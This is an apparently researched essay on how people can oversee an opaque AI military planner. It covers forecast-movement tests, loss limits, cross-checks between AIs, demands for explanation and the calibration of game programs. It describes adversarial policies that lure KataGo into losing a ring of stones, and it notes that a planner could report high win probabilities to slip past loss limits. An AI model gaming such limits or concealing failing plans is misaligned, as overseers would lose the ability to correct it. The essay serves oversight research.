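AI systems do not automatically have the property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which modern language models violated it on simple synthetic data. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures one way of violating it, where a model's starting belief predicts which way it will move on average. A model is entrenched if its beliefs that start at 80% end up higher on average after it reasons about them. A coherent forecaster's 80% forecasts can rise more often than they fall, but the falls must then be larger, so that the average stays at 80%.

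### How much a win probability should move

A trajectory can have the right average and still swing far too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test for this from the martingale property. The test uses only the reported probabilities and, if known, the final outcome, so people can apply it without understanding the plan or knowing what evidence the planner received.

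"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps revising a probability should, on average, be becoming more certain of the outcome.

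For example, the planner at 80% has an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its forecast has a ¼ chance of falling to 50%, a squared change of 0.09, and a ¾ chance of rising to 90%, a squared change of 0.01. The expected movement is therefore ¼ × 0.09 + ¾ × 0.01 = 0.03. Uncertainty would be 0.25 after the fall and 0.09 after the rise, a weighted average of 0.13, which is 0.03 lower than before.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability goes from *p* to *q*, then

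movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

and the right-hand side averages zero because *q* averages *p*. The formula also shows what the test detects. The excess is positive when a forecaster above one half tends to come down, or one below it tends to go up, so it measures a habit of drifting back towards 50%.

In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin is tails, she drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her starting uncertainty of ¼ × ¾. The same equality holds for any process that ends in certainty, so the expected movement over a whole plan depends only on the planner's starting forecast.

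A planner whose forecast started at 80% for every plan and always fell to 50% before the outcome was known would fail this test badly. The fall would add 0.09 (0.3 squared) to the total, and the final jump to 0% or 100% would add 0.25 (0.5 squared). The total would be 0.34, more than twice the 0.16 expected on average from a starting forecast of 80%.

#### One plan and many

A single trajectory has to be very erratic before anyone can reject it. Starting from one half, expected movement is 0.25. Movement is never negative, so by the same reasoning as for the officer's winnings, it can exceed 5 no more than 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin lower that cutoff to 2.69 by limiting how much movement can vary, and a longer proof lowers it to about 2.07. Based on numerical work, they believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. To reach even that over ten daily changes, the planner's forecast would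 have to move by about 36 percentage points a day.

It is impossible to tell from a single trajectory that a forecast moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, and if he wins, his probability of winning will have risen to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. The forecast for a garrison that only has to hold out until a relief force arrives could rise just as smoothly.

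With many plans, people can test whether average movement matches the average reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing so only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 12 completed plans whose forecasts began at 50%, or 19 whose forecasts began at 80%. That is the minimum for the statistics to work, and finding small faults takes more. In one of their simulations, a forecaster gave slightly too little weight to each new signal, and the test detected this 13% of the time with ten trajectories and 63% with a hundred.

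#### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three collections of real probabilities.

| Source | Events | Movement as a share of what it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters, world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 120% |
| Fangraphs, baseball win probabilities, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 93% |
| Betfair, prices during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 105% |

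The 3,408 forecasters made over 590,000 estimates about geopolitical events, and they revised them about 20% more than what they learned justified. This excess movement tended to persist in the same people. Among those who made more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. If planners are similar, a record of their earlier plans would show which planners overreact.

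Random error in the reported numbers can also produce excess movement, which matters for an AI system whose answers vary slightly from run to run. In a simulation, error that spread most reports over a 20-point range around 50% raised the ratio to 1.08. Error alone would have to be implausibly large to explain the forecasters' ratio of 1.20.

Fangraphs is the closest of the three to a military planner, because a program calculates its probabilities by looking up how often teams won from similar positions in the past. When a San Diego batter tied a game with a home run in the eighth inning in May 2008, his team's estimated chance of winning rose from 26.8% to 59.6%. Overall, the estimates moved about 7% too little, which is a small gap but far too consistent to be chance. Augenblick and Rabin are not sure why. Baseball may have changed over the ten years of games that the program uses, or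 the program's categories may leave out something that matters.

They also show how a well-calibrated program can fail the test. Suppose a team that leads 2–0 always goes on to win, while teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time. A program that considers only the current score will lower its forecast from 100% to 75% when the other team scores, even though the leading team is still certain to win. The 75% is correct on average for all games at 2–1, so a calibration check doesn't reveal the fault. A planner that evaluates only the current map would have the same fault if how a position arose affects what happens next.

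The Betfair prices came closest to the ideal, and their excess fell from 4.6% to 1.2% when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. But prices are a doubtful substitute for beliefs. In *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations* (2022), Augenblick and Lazarus explain that investors pay extra for protection against bad outcomes, so prices make those outcomes look more likely than investors think they are. Even after allowing for this, they found that probabilities taken from options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much to fit plausible attitudes to risk.

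A planner can pass this test and still be wrong. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster who started at 60% when the evidence justified 50%, and then updated correctly, almost always passed. A planner can also pass by ignoring evidence. If it reports 80% every day until the plan ends, and 80% of its plans succeed, its movement is 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure. That averages 0.16, as it should, even though the planner gave no warning of the failures. Whether it should have warned of them depends on how much evidence about the outcome was available each day.

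## Rival rules: loss limits, cross-checks and the demand for understanding

Every measure of deviation starts from the planner's own forecasts, and there are serious objections to using those forecasts to decide when people should stop and review the plan. One alternative is for people to set loss limits that apply whatever the AI forecasts. Another is to have several AIs check each other's plans before anyone acts. The most restrictive is to refuse any plan that nobody can explain.

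### Limits that no forecast can relax

Armed forces already decide in advance when to give up on some operations. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Operational Terms and Graphics* (1997) defines abort criteria as circumstances, set beforehand from a risk analysis, in which success is no longer probable and the operation is therefore ended. The criteria can concern the weather, the enemy, the troops and equipment available, or losses during execution.

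The U.S. Army (2011) explains the procedure in a manual on air assaults, in which helicopters carry troops to an objective. Before take-off, the staff check a list of conditions, from the weather to the enemy weapons within range of the landing zones, and recommend that the commander go, delay or abort. The commander then keeps checking the abort criteria until the operation is over. If one is met, he first considers a delay, then a diversion, and aborts only if neither would solve the problem. A single lift of helicopters can turn back without ending the mission.

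People who want loss limits for an AI's plan can point out that, under a test based only on forecasts, a predicted loss would not count against the plan, however large it was. If the planner gives a 96% chance that the enemy will destroy a division, the division's destruction fits the forecast and triggers no review. Some losses also cannot be undone. A headquarters may be able to make up a lost week, but it cannot bring back a garrison that was killed before a review found the plan was wrong.

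Someone other than the planner has to set some of the limits on a plan, because a planner built only to maximise the chance of winning will sacrifice anything its designers did not tell it to protect. The law of war, for example, forbids killing prisoners however much it might help, and a government may decide that it can't lose its second city and stay in the war.

The attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in April 1980 shows a fixed minimum at work. The mission needed at least six working helicopters at a refuelling site on the way, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* notes that the plan recorded this number. According to the State Department's *After Action Report*, only five were fit to continue. The commander on the scene reported this to the joint task force commander, who told Washington that he intended to abort, and the President agreed.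 Because the number was already in the plan, nobody had to work out at the refuelling site whether five might do. (Stopping had dangers of its own. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter collided with one of the refuelling aircraft.)

The planners could set that minimum because they knew what the helicopters were for. In general, a staff can set abort criteria only if it knows what success requires, because the criteria describe what would make success improbable. When the plan is opaque, the AI has to supply these minimums as part of its forecast. But a government can limit the losses it will accept without knowing anything about the plan, for example by deciding that 800 casualties are too many.

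Limits in military doctrine are flexible. The U.S. Army manual leaves the decision to abort with the commander and lets a higher headquarters waive the weather minimums for a critical operation. It also lists the mission's importance among the factors that determine abort criteria, because some air assaults may have to go ahead in conditions that would normally stop them. This flexibility is risky with an AI planner, which can output a high win probability every time losses reach the limit. If anyone may waive a limit, it should be a headquarters above the one running the operation, and the planner's own win probability should not count as a reason to waive it.

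A loss limit tight enough to protect people will also stop planned sacrifices. Take the 1,000 river crossings again, of which 600 will succeed, and suppose the town's garrison accounts for most of the early losses. By day five, losses pass 200 in 90% of both the successes and the failures. They pass 400 in 1% of the successes and 6% of the failures, which together make up the 3% in the forecast. They pass 800 in none of the successes and 0.5% of the failures.

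| Limit on losses by day five | Good plans stopped, of 600 | Bad plans stopped, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 540 | 360 |
| 400 | 6 | 24 |
| 800 | 0 | 2 |

A loss limit of 200 stops nine plans in ten, good and bad alike, and a limit of 800 stops almost none. A limit of 400 looks well chosen, since four-fifths of the plans it stops are failing, but a staff would have no reason to pick 400 without the forecast. If the staff takes the figure from the planner, the limit is in effect a deviation trigger, and a planner that overstated its expected losses would also raise the limit.

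Supporters of fixed limits can answer that they want to cap the losses from a failed plan, not detect which plans are failing, and that they will give up some good plans to keep that cap. That is a fair answer, and it means that people can use both rules. They would base the limit on the losses they can bear and the trigger on the planner's forecasts.

Before it sees any forecast, a government might set a limit of 800 losses over the twenty days of the river crossing. If the planner then gives an 8% chance of passing 800, the commander knows before anyone moves that the limit will stop about one such plan in twelve. The commander can accept that, ask for a safer plan, or ask the government for a higher limit. Once the operation starts, the trigger works as before, with a review if losses pass 400 by day five. If the total passed 800 on day eighteen, it would not be a deviation under the 5%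 rule, but the operation would still have to stop.

The Iran mission had a forecast as well as a minimum number of helicopters. An official review quoted by The Christian Science Monitor found that eighteen months of statistics on the same type of helicopter seemed to support the planners' view that taking eight was an acceptable risk. If each helicopter had a 90% chance of being fit to continue, and breakdowns were independent, at least six would be ready 96% of the time with eight helicopters and 99.8% of the time with ten. The review found no operational or logistical obstacle to using ten, apart from the need for secrecy. A forecast made before a mission can therefore show how likely a limit is to end it and whether a larger reserve is worth having.

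The planner has to be given the loss limits before it makes its forecast. Otherwise its 60% chance of success will include cases in which the plan would have succeeded after losses passed 800, even though the headquarters will now stop the plan in those cases. People also have to decide in advance what stopping means in each phase. The Army's sequence of delay, divert and abort is a better model for this than a single order to stop.

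### When several AIs agree

Hill and Blair, who used Vicksburg to argue that a good AI plan may look senseless, would check plans before anyone carries them out. They take their method from artillery, which fires only when separately computed firing data match within a set tolerance. In the same way, they would trust a plan when several AIs, built independently and perhaps with different algorithms or training data, converge on it. They call this calibration by consensus. What they call calibration by disagreement uses conflicting recommendations as a signal for a human to step in and find the cause, much as gunners use a first round that misses to correct the next. (In both phrases, calibration means checking one source against another, not the match between stated probabilities and frequencies.)

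The main advantage of cross-checks is speed. AIs can compare answers about as fast as they produce them, and people need to look only where the answers differ. Without such checks, Hill and Blair argue, a human supervisor either approves everything or slows the whole system to human speed. Cross-checks also happen before the first casualty, whereas nobody can test a committed forecast until the operation has begun.

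If three AIs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will give the same answer 52% of the time, and that answer will be right in over 98% of those cases.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how far real models can be from that ideal. The researchers used 100 programming tasks and three models from rival companies, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have newer successors. Before work began on a task, each model estimated the chance that an agent built on that model would complete it. The researchers converted each estimate into a prediction of success or failure, using 50% as the cutoff. All three predictions matched on 87% of the tasks, but the shared prediction was right on only 13% of those, or about 11 tasks.

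The models were far too optimistic. Their agents completed between 22% and 35% of the tasks, so predicting failure every time would have been right at least 65% of the time for each agent. On yes-or-no questions, agreement between independent sources makes an answer more likely to be correct only if each source is right more than half the time. Three independent AIs that are each right 30% of the time will be right in only about 7% of the cases where they all agree.

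The 13% figure may be a little harsh. Each model was predicting its own agent's result, so the three could agree and be right about one agent but wrong about another. Kaddour and colleagues do not explain how they scored such cases.

The study gives more support to acting on disagreement than to trusting consensus. In another condition, the models saw finished code and were told to look for bugs before giving a probability. All three agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. The models were also judging completed work this time, so the instructions may not explain the whole change. A human who checked every disagreement would have checked 56 tasks in 100 instead of 13, and most of the unchecked agreements would still have been wrong.

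The study shows that models from different makers can share the same error. Its evidence applies only loosely here, because it concerned writing software, not planning a campaign, and Hill and Blair want AIs to compare plans rather than predictions of success. Artillery has a milder form of this weakness, because two teams that compute from the same wrong map reference will agree and miss. But gunners can see where the shell lands, and the U.S. Army and Marine Corps define adjustment of fire as relying on observed fire. Planning AIs that learned from the same war games and use the same intelligence reports could agree on a bad plan, and nothing would correct them until the operation was under way. Forecasts committed in advance are closer to the gunners' method than a panel of AIs is, because they test the planner against events.

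Consensus might also filter out the plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep. If Grant had needed his generals to agree on a plan, Sherman would have voted for Memphis. Equally strong AIs might all find the same strange but excellent plan, as several strong Go programs might all find move 37. But if one AI is much better than the rest, the others will probably not produce its best plans. A human then has to settle the disagreement, but cannot follow the plan and has no better grounds for choosing.

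Forecasts would help that person decide which events to watch. A second AI can forecast the events of the planner's plan, and the ones to watch are those on which the two forecasts differ most. If the planner gives a 96% chance that the town falls by day five and the second AI gives 50%, the town is 12.5 times as likely to hold out on the second forecast (50%) as on the first (4%). The doubting officer could also bet on the second AI's forecast as a rival to the planner's.

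### Refusing what nobody can explain

Some people would not carry out an opaque plan at all. This is a natural position for those in the debate over autonomous weapons who call for meaningful human control, the principle that people should make decisions to use force and understand them well enough to answer for them. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* describes senior US officers and officials taking a related view at a 2019 conference. Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the Air Force wanted a human, at a minimum, to look at an algorithm's output and ask, "does this make sense?" James McPherson, a senior civilian in the Army, said that US commanders would always keep full responsibility for the weapons they employ.

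Responsibility is the hardest part of this case to answer. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the harm an attack is likely to do to civilians against the military advantage they expect from it. A commander who does not know why the plan calls for destroying a bridge cannot judge what advantage the attack would bring. The planner could give two win probabilities, say 60% with the attack and 55% without it, but the commander could not check the difference. A committed forecast doesn't help, because once the attack has happened, events cannot show what would have happened without it.

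Stadelmann argues in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that machine-learning models output what is most plausible given their training data, typically with optimistic confidence, even though plausible output can be false. In his example, a question describes a surgeon as a boy's father and asks who the surgeon is to the boy. A language model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, apparently because the question resembles a well-known riddle with that answer.

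Small error rates also add up. An inspection system that classifies 95% of images correctly will make at least one mistake on 78.5% of items that require 30 images each, if the errors are independent. A campaign plan could easily depend on 30 separate judgements.

Because decisions in war often cannot be reversed, Stadelmann concludes that a human who can independently verify an AI's results must do so. An opaque plan cannot meet this condition because the people carrying it out cannot check it, though he does not say outright that nobody should execute an unexplained plan.

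Stadelmann also doubts that oversight is enough. People with no real part in a decision get bored and start to approve things mechanically, so he wants AI systems and their users to learn from each other over a long period. The AI would explain its recommendations and the users would correct it. His criticism is a problem for committed forecasts, because a staff that only compares readings with a list has very little part in the decision. He also wants to leave room for mercy, and a commander who doesn't know what role a town plays in the plan can't judge whether the plan could spare it.

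Hill and Blair reply that the demand for understanding would deprive commanders of the best plans. They claim that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the harder it will be to understand immediately, because training optimises the system for performance, not for being understood. Asking for an explanation may only produce a story that satisfies the listener but has little to do with how the system reached its answer, like a parent's account of Santa Claus. Nobody would have time to check the story in a fast-moving war, and a commander who rejected the plan might lose to an enemy who used AI more freely.

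They are right to worry about false explanations, but they have little evidence that creative plans are the least explainable. They offer two examples from games, AlphaGo's move 37 and AlphaStar, a program whose strategies in the video game StarCraft II struck top players as "unimaginably unusual". They cite no study that rated a range of plans for both creativity and comprehensibility. People also remember move 37 because AlphaGo won, and a baffling move that loses a game seldom becomes famous.

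Vicksburg is itself a counterexample, since Grant's plan was creative and Sherman understood it. The claim also concerns only immediate comprehension. A staff might understand a strange plan after studying it for three days, and campaign planning, unlike missile defence, often allows that much time.

A baffling plan may still be unlikely to be creative, even if most creative plans are baffling. In a hypothetical example, an AI produces 100 plans, of which 5 are brilliant, 15 are badly flawed and 80 are ordinary. Officers can't make sense of 4 of the brilliant plans, 9 of the flawed ones and 8 of the ordinary ones. Only 4 of the 21 baffling plans are therefore brilliant, while 9 are badly flawed. A ban on baffling plans would block 4 of the 5 brilliant plans and 9 of the 15 flawed ones. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how early a committed forecast would have exposed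 the nine flawed plans.

Forecasts cannot expose a bad plan until something happens that is more likely under a bad plan than a good one. If a plan sacrifices a division on day two and the first such event could come only on day six, reviewing the forecasts cannot save the division. The case for demanding understanding is strongest for plans like that. The river crossing has a mild version of this problem, because the garrison is already gone when the town falls, and the town's fall reveals almost nothing about the plan.

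A commander can ask the planner for a version of the plan in which informative events come before irreversible ones. The commander can also ask what each sacrifice is for and have the planner turn its answer into forecasts. If the answer is that the town is bait, the planner should also give the probability that the enemy's reserves will be moving towards it by day three. People still could not check the planner's reasoning, but they could find out whether the reserves had moved. If the reserves had not moved, there might still be time to withdraw the garrison.

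## Are the win probabilities of search-based planners calibrated?

If a planner gives a 90% chance that the enemy's reserves will be moving by day three, a headquarters needs to know whether the planner's probabilities are calibrated. No planner has finished enough campaigns for anyone to check. The nearest evidence comes from game-playing programs, which also search through possible sequences of moves and can report a win probability at every turn. Their developers have millions of recorded games to check those probabilities against.

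A search-based planner's win probabilities can be accurate for games between copies of the same program, as long as people keep fitting them to results. Against other opponents, they can be badly wrong, even when they are close to 100%.

### Where the number comes from

KataGo is an open-source program for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes how it went from random play to superhuman strength in 19 days by playing 4.2 million games against itself.

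Those games supplied about 241 million training examples, each a position paired with the game's eventual result. From these, the program's value network, a neural network, learned to estimate which side would win. Its penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so the penalty is 0.36 if it gave the eventual winner 70% and 1.20 if it gave 30%. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so training pushes the network's outputs towards the win frequencies in the games it was trained on.

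The value network judges a position without looking ahead. KataGo looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the highest total of

average value so far + 1.1 × prior × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the network's estimate of how promising a move is before any search. Suppose move A has averaged 62% over 80 visits and has a prior of 0.6, while move B has averaged 58% over 19 visits and has a prior of 0.3. B's total is 0.74 and A's is 0.70. B's is higher because the search has examined it less, so the search looks at B next. When the search reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and that value enters the average of every move on the path leading there.

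The figure at the root (the current position) is the average over everything the search has visited, about 61% in this example.

Stockfish, the leading chess program, assumes that each side picks its best move at every turn, according to its developers. The value at the root is therefore the value at the end of a single line of best play, not an average.

### A win for whom, against whom

KataGo estimates the chance of winning if both sides play on as it did in its training games, without accounting for the actual opponent.

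A win probability of 60% in Go describes how often fallible players win from such a position, not the chance of winning with perfect play. Go has no dice or hidden information, so a perfect player would already know the result. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, point out that a perfect network's win rates could cluster at 0%, 50% and 100%.

Those players were also weaker than the KataGo that people consult. To produce more games, Wu had them search thoroughly on only a quarter of their turns, up to 600 positions at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns they stopped at 100 or 200. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used 100,000 visits per position in most of their analysis.

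For a headquarters, the more serious problem is that people carry out the plan, and they make mistakes the planner may not account for. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a Go game in which Black, the weaker player, starts with a large handicap. Black's lead in points can shrink steadily while KataGo's win rate for Black stays above 90%, until the lead is gone and the win rate suddenly flips. The high win rate would be right if KataGo took over Black's stones, but Black is going to keep making mistakes. A planner that assumes flawless river crossings could likewise report 90% while a tired division fell further behind each day. In the Go game, the lead in points gives an earlier warning than the win rate, which is a reason to forecast indicators as well as the win probability.

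Spight goes further in *On the accuracy of winrates*, a post on a Go forum, arguing that these figures are not win rates of anything known. If a program gives White 60%, he writes, that does not mean White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games played under known conditions, so nobody can test the figure against play. He is partly right, because KataGo's network learned from games by a series of earlier versions of itself, and the search then averages the network's outputs, so the final figure isn't the frequency of any one thing. But anyone can test the figure for a fixed version and search length by having the program play both sides from a thousand positions that it rates at 60% and counting the wins. The result will apply only to that version and search length.

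The word "win" also needs defining. Until July 2019, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a chess program that, like KataGo, learned from self-play, counted a draw as half a win, so a figure of 70% could mean 70% wins and 30% losses, or 40% wins and 60% draws. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes the change to separate probabilities for wins, draws and losses. Military campaigns can also end in stalemate, and a planner that counts stalemate as half a win can report 70% for a plan that will probably not reach its goal.

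### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

A planner recommends whichever option has the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the recommended option's estimate is therefore too high on average, even when the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose ten plans each have a true 60% chance of success, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 67.7%, which is 7.7 points too high. The average overestimate would be 2.8 points with two plans and 12.5 with a hundred. Considering more plans therefore raises the planner's estimate for the one it picks, even when the added plans are no more likely to succeed.

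The effect is smaller if one plan is clearly the best, because the planner would have picked it anyway. It is also smaller if the estimates for all the plans share the same errors. A planner that overestimates the enemy's strength will underrate all ten plans, which makes the figure wrong but doesn't affect the choice.

Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true chances of plans in a set vary about as much as the planner's errors do, half of an estimate's distance from the average is error, so in a set that averages 60%, a plan rated 68% should be lowered to 64%. In the example above, where all ten plans are equally good, the right figure is 60%.

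A planner would need no correction if its estimates were calibrated for the options it was choosing among, but a value network can be calibrated across all the positions in its training games and still overrate the moves it chooses. Those positions range from hopeless to won, so the gap between an estimate of 40% and one of 68% mostly reflects a real difference. Ten candidate moves from the same position are often nearly equal, so the gaps between their estimates may be mostly noise, and the highest estimate is then likely to be too high. A headquarters should check calibration on the plans the planner recommended, since those are the only ones anyone carries out.

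#### Errors that travel up the tree

A tree search makes this kind of choice again at every step. When Stockfish picks its own best move, it favours positions where it overestimates its chances, but when it picks the opponent's best reply, it favours positions where it underestimates them, so the errors partly cancel. A planner that treats the enemy's actions as chance events picks only its own moves, so its errors don't cancel in this way. With two steps and ten equally good options at each, it picks the highest of a hundred estimates, and the overestimate grows from 7.7 points to 12.5.

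Averaging avoids much of this, since the average of a hundred independent 5-point errors is off by only about half a point. Many programs also don't rely on a high value that comes from only a few visits. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of KataGo, chose its moves purely by how often the search had visited them.

But averages change slowly. If the first 900 visits to a plan average 70%, and the next 100 average 20% because the search has found a strong reply, the overall average is still 65%. Averaging can also make a search abandon a good plan too soon. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) uses a test with a chain of ten steps. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.9, stopping later gives less and less, and reaching the end gives 1. A standard averaging search recommends stopping at once. It might likewise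 reject a campaign that looks worse at every step until the last.

### How chess programs fit their figures to results

Stockfish's search produces a score, and a separate formula turns the score into a probability. Since version 15.1, Stockfish's developers have set the scale so that a score of +1 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. They fit the formula to games that Stockfish plays against itself at about a minute per side. With a typical amount of material on the board, the version of September 2026 works out at roughly

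win chance = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − score) / 0.2))

A score of +0.5 means about an 8% chance of winning, and +1.5 means about 92%. Most of the remaining probability is for a draw. At a score of zero, the formula gives a 98.7% chance of a draw.

The developers fitted the first such formula, introduced in July 2020, to a few million games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), which includes the note accompanying the change, reports a rather close match with the data, especially between 5% and 95%. This is good evidence that such a program can be calibrated against itself, although the developers checked the formula against the same games they had used to fit it. The note's wording suggests a weaker match at the extremes, which a commander would care about most.

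The fit does not last. In January 2026 the developers repeated it with 3.1 million games and barely had to change anything; the constant that sets the scale went from 377 to 385 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026). On 1 September they repeated it with 109 million positions from about two million games that recent versions had played in late August, and the constant fell from 385 to 304 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, 2026).

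Stockfish had therefore been displaying +0.78 in positions that it went on to win half the time. If the old curve was about as steep as the new one, Stockfish had put its chance of winning them at only 20 to 25%. The note doesn't explain the shift, but changes to the program had most likely altered the scale of its raw scores. The correction changed only the displayed figures, not how Stockfish plays. A planner can evidently choose excellent moves while its stated probabilities are wrong by a factor of two, so a record of winning is not evidence of calibration. A military planner would need a new fit after every update, but no headquarters can run two million campaigns in ten days to supply the data.

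Published checks of this kind are harder to find for Go. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tests the program on endgame puzzles whose correct answers can be computed with an exact solver. This mainly measures how well KataGo chooses moves, rather than whether it wins about 70% of the time when it estimates a 70% chance of winning.

#### Changing the players

Lc0's probabilities come directly from a network that learned from self-play, and its developers have corrected them several times. They adjusted the amount of randomness in the training games and removed the effect of deliberately induced blunders, but found that the probabilities still needed adjusting to the players. A feature described by Lc0 (2023) recalculates the chances of a win, draw and loss from both players' ratings, which users enter. Without it, Lc0's strong networks gave about a 58% chance of a draw from the starting position.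 Stockfish's developers report that top programs of similar strength draw nearly 100% of such games, at least with enough thinking time.

*Chess Strategy Using WDL Numbers* (2023) found an error in the same direction. It compared Lc0's predictions after the tenth move with the results of high-quality correspondence games, in which players have days to think. Lc0 predicted too many wins and too few draws.

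Human players differ in the other direction. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on the chess site Lichess, analysed about 4,500 recent games and found that Lichess's formula for converting Stockfish scores into expected points did not fit grandmasters, because the formula reflects weaker players. By that formula, a player one pawn ahead can expect 59% of the points, counting a draw as half. Stockfish playing itself from a score of +1 would get about 75%. An AI that gives a win probability for a military plan likewise needs to state how competent it assumes both armies to be.

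### Two moves at one in ten thousand

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program behind much of this work, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Experts at first took its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, for a mistake. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the stone was in exactly the right place to win about a hundred moves later.

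*AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) explains that the often-quoted odds of 1 in 10,000 for this move were AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would have played it, not of the chance of winning. One strange move in one won game is also no evidence about calibration.

AlphaGo played other odd moves that had no deep purpose. It maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so once a win was secure, its objective did not favour efficient moves over wasteful ones. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen recall that observers at first took these "slack" moves for mistakes. Similarly, when a military planner reports a 98% chance of winning and its plan gives up a town, the loss may be bait, or holding the town may simply not have raised the 98%. Asking for the win probability with the town held would help the commander distinguish the two. If the figure is the same, sacrificing the garrison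 does not improve the chance of winning.

In the fourth game, Lee played an astonishing move, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones at move 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led the team, wrote afterwards that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87", according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). For those eight moves, the network's output still indicated that AlphaGo would probably win, although it was already losing. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned.

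The search may have hardly considered the wedge. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalls Hassabis saying in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee playing it below 1 in 10,000. That account is second-hand, but KataGo's formula shows how so low a prior could have this effect. After 10,000 visits to a position, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of only 0.011. KataGo also subtracts up to 0.2 from untried moves, and the bonus would not offset the full 0.2 until the search had visited the position more than three million times. A prior that low can therefore keep a reply out of the search, and the win probability then describes a game in which the enemy never makes that reply.

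A review trigger that compared Lee's moves with AlphaGo's predictions might have gone off at move 78, well before the win probability fell. KataGo's network could provide these predictions, since Wu also trained it to predict the opponent's next move. But a Go position has hundreds of legal moves, and players fairly often choose one that looked very unlikely, so the trigger would have to add up the surprises over the game, as the doubting officer's bets do.

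### Positions unlike the training games

A value network is calibrated, at best, for positions like those it was trained on, and even a small rule change can make it miscalibrated. In Go, White plays second and receives compensation points called komi. AlphaGo's value network was trained on games with a komi of 7.5, while some servers use 6.5. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that gives a separate win rate for each komi. In one position, it gives Black a 42% chance of winning at 6.5 and 34% at 7.5. A network trained only on 7.5 would underestimate Black's chance by 8 percentage points in a 6.5 game, even with nothing unusual on the board.

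They also cite a match that DeepZenGo, another program, lost to the professional Mi Yuting because of the one-point difference. KataGo's training varied the komi, some other rules and the board size, which helps it handle changes that its designer thought of. A military simulator can vary the weather and the enemy's strength for the same reason.

Scharre describes OpenAI Five, a group of programs that played the team combat game Dota 2. Its final version won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. But in a match where the audience had picked a poor set of characters for it, the system kept using its familiar tactics and played badly. The researchers had to modify the model by hand whenever the game's makers added characters or changed the map.

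An opponent can look for such weaknesses deliberately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using games against a fixed copy of it. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though not by playing Go well. Its main attack was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo failed to defend the ring in time, and its estimated win probability stayed high until shortly before it lost the stones. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help.

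This result is consistent with KataGo's calibration on its own games. Rings of that kind were presumably rare in self-play, so large errors about them had almost no effect on the average. The attacker then steered every game towards them. Average calibration offers little protection against an enemy who can choose where to fight. A high win probability is the most dangerous, because few people will look for problems in a plan that is given a 99% chance of success.

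Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

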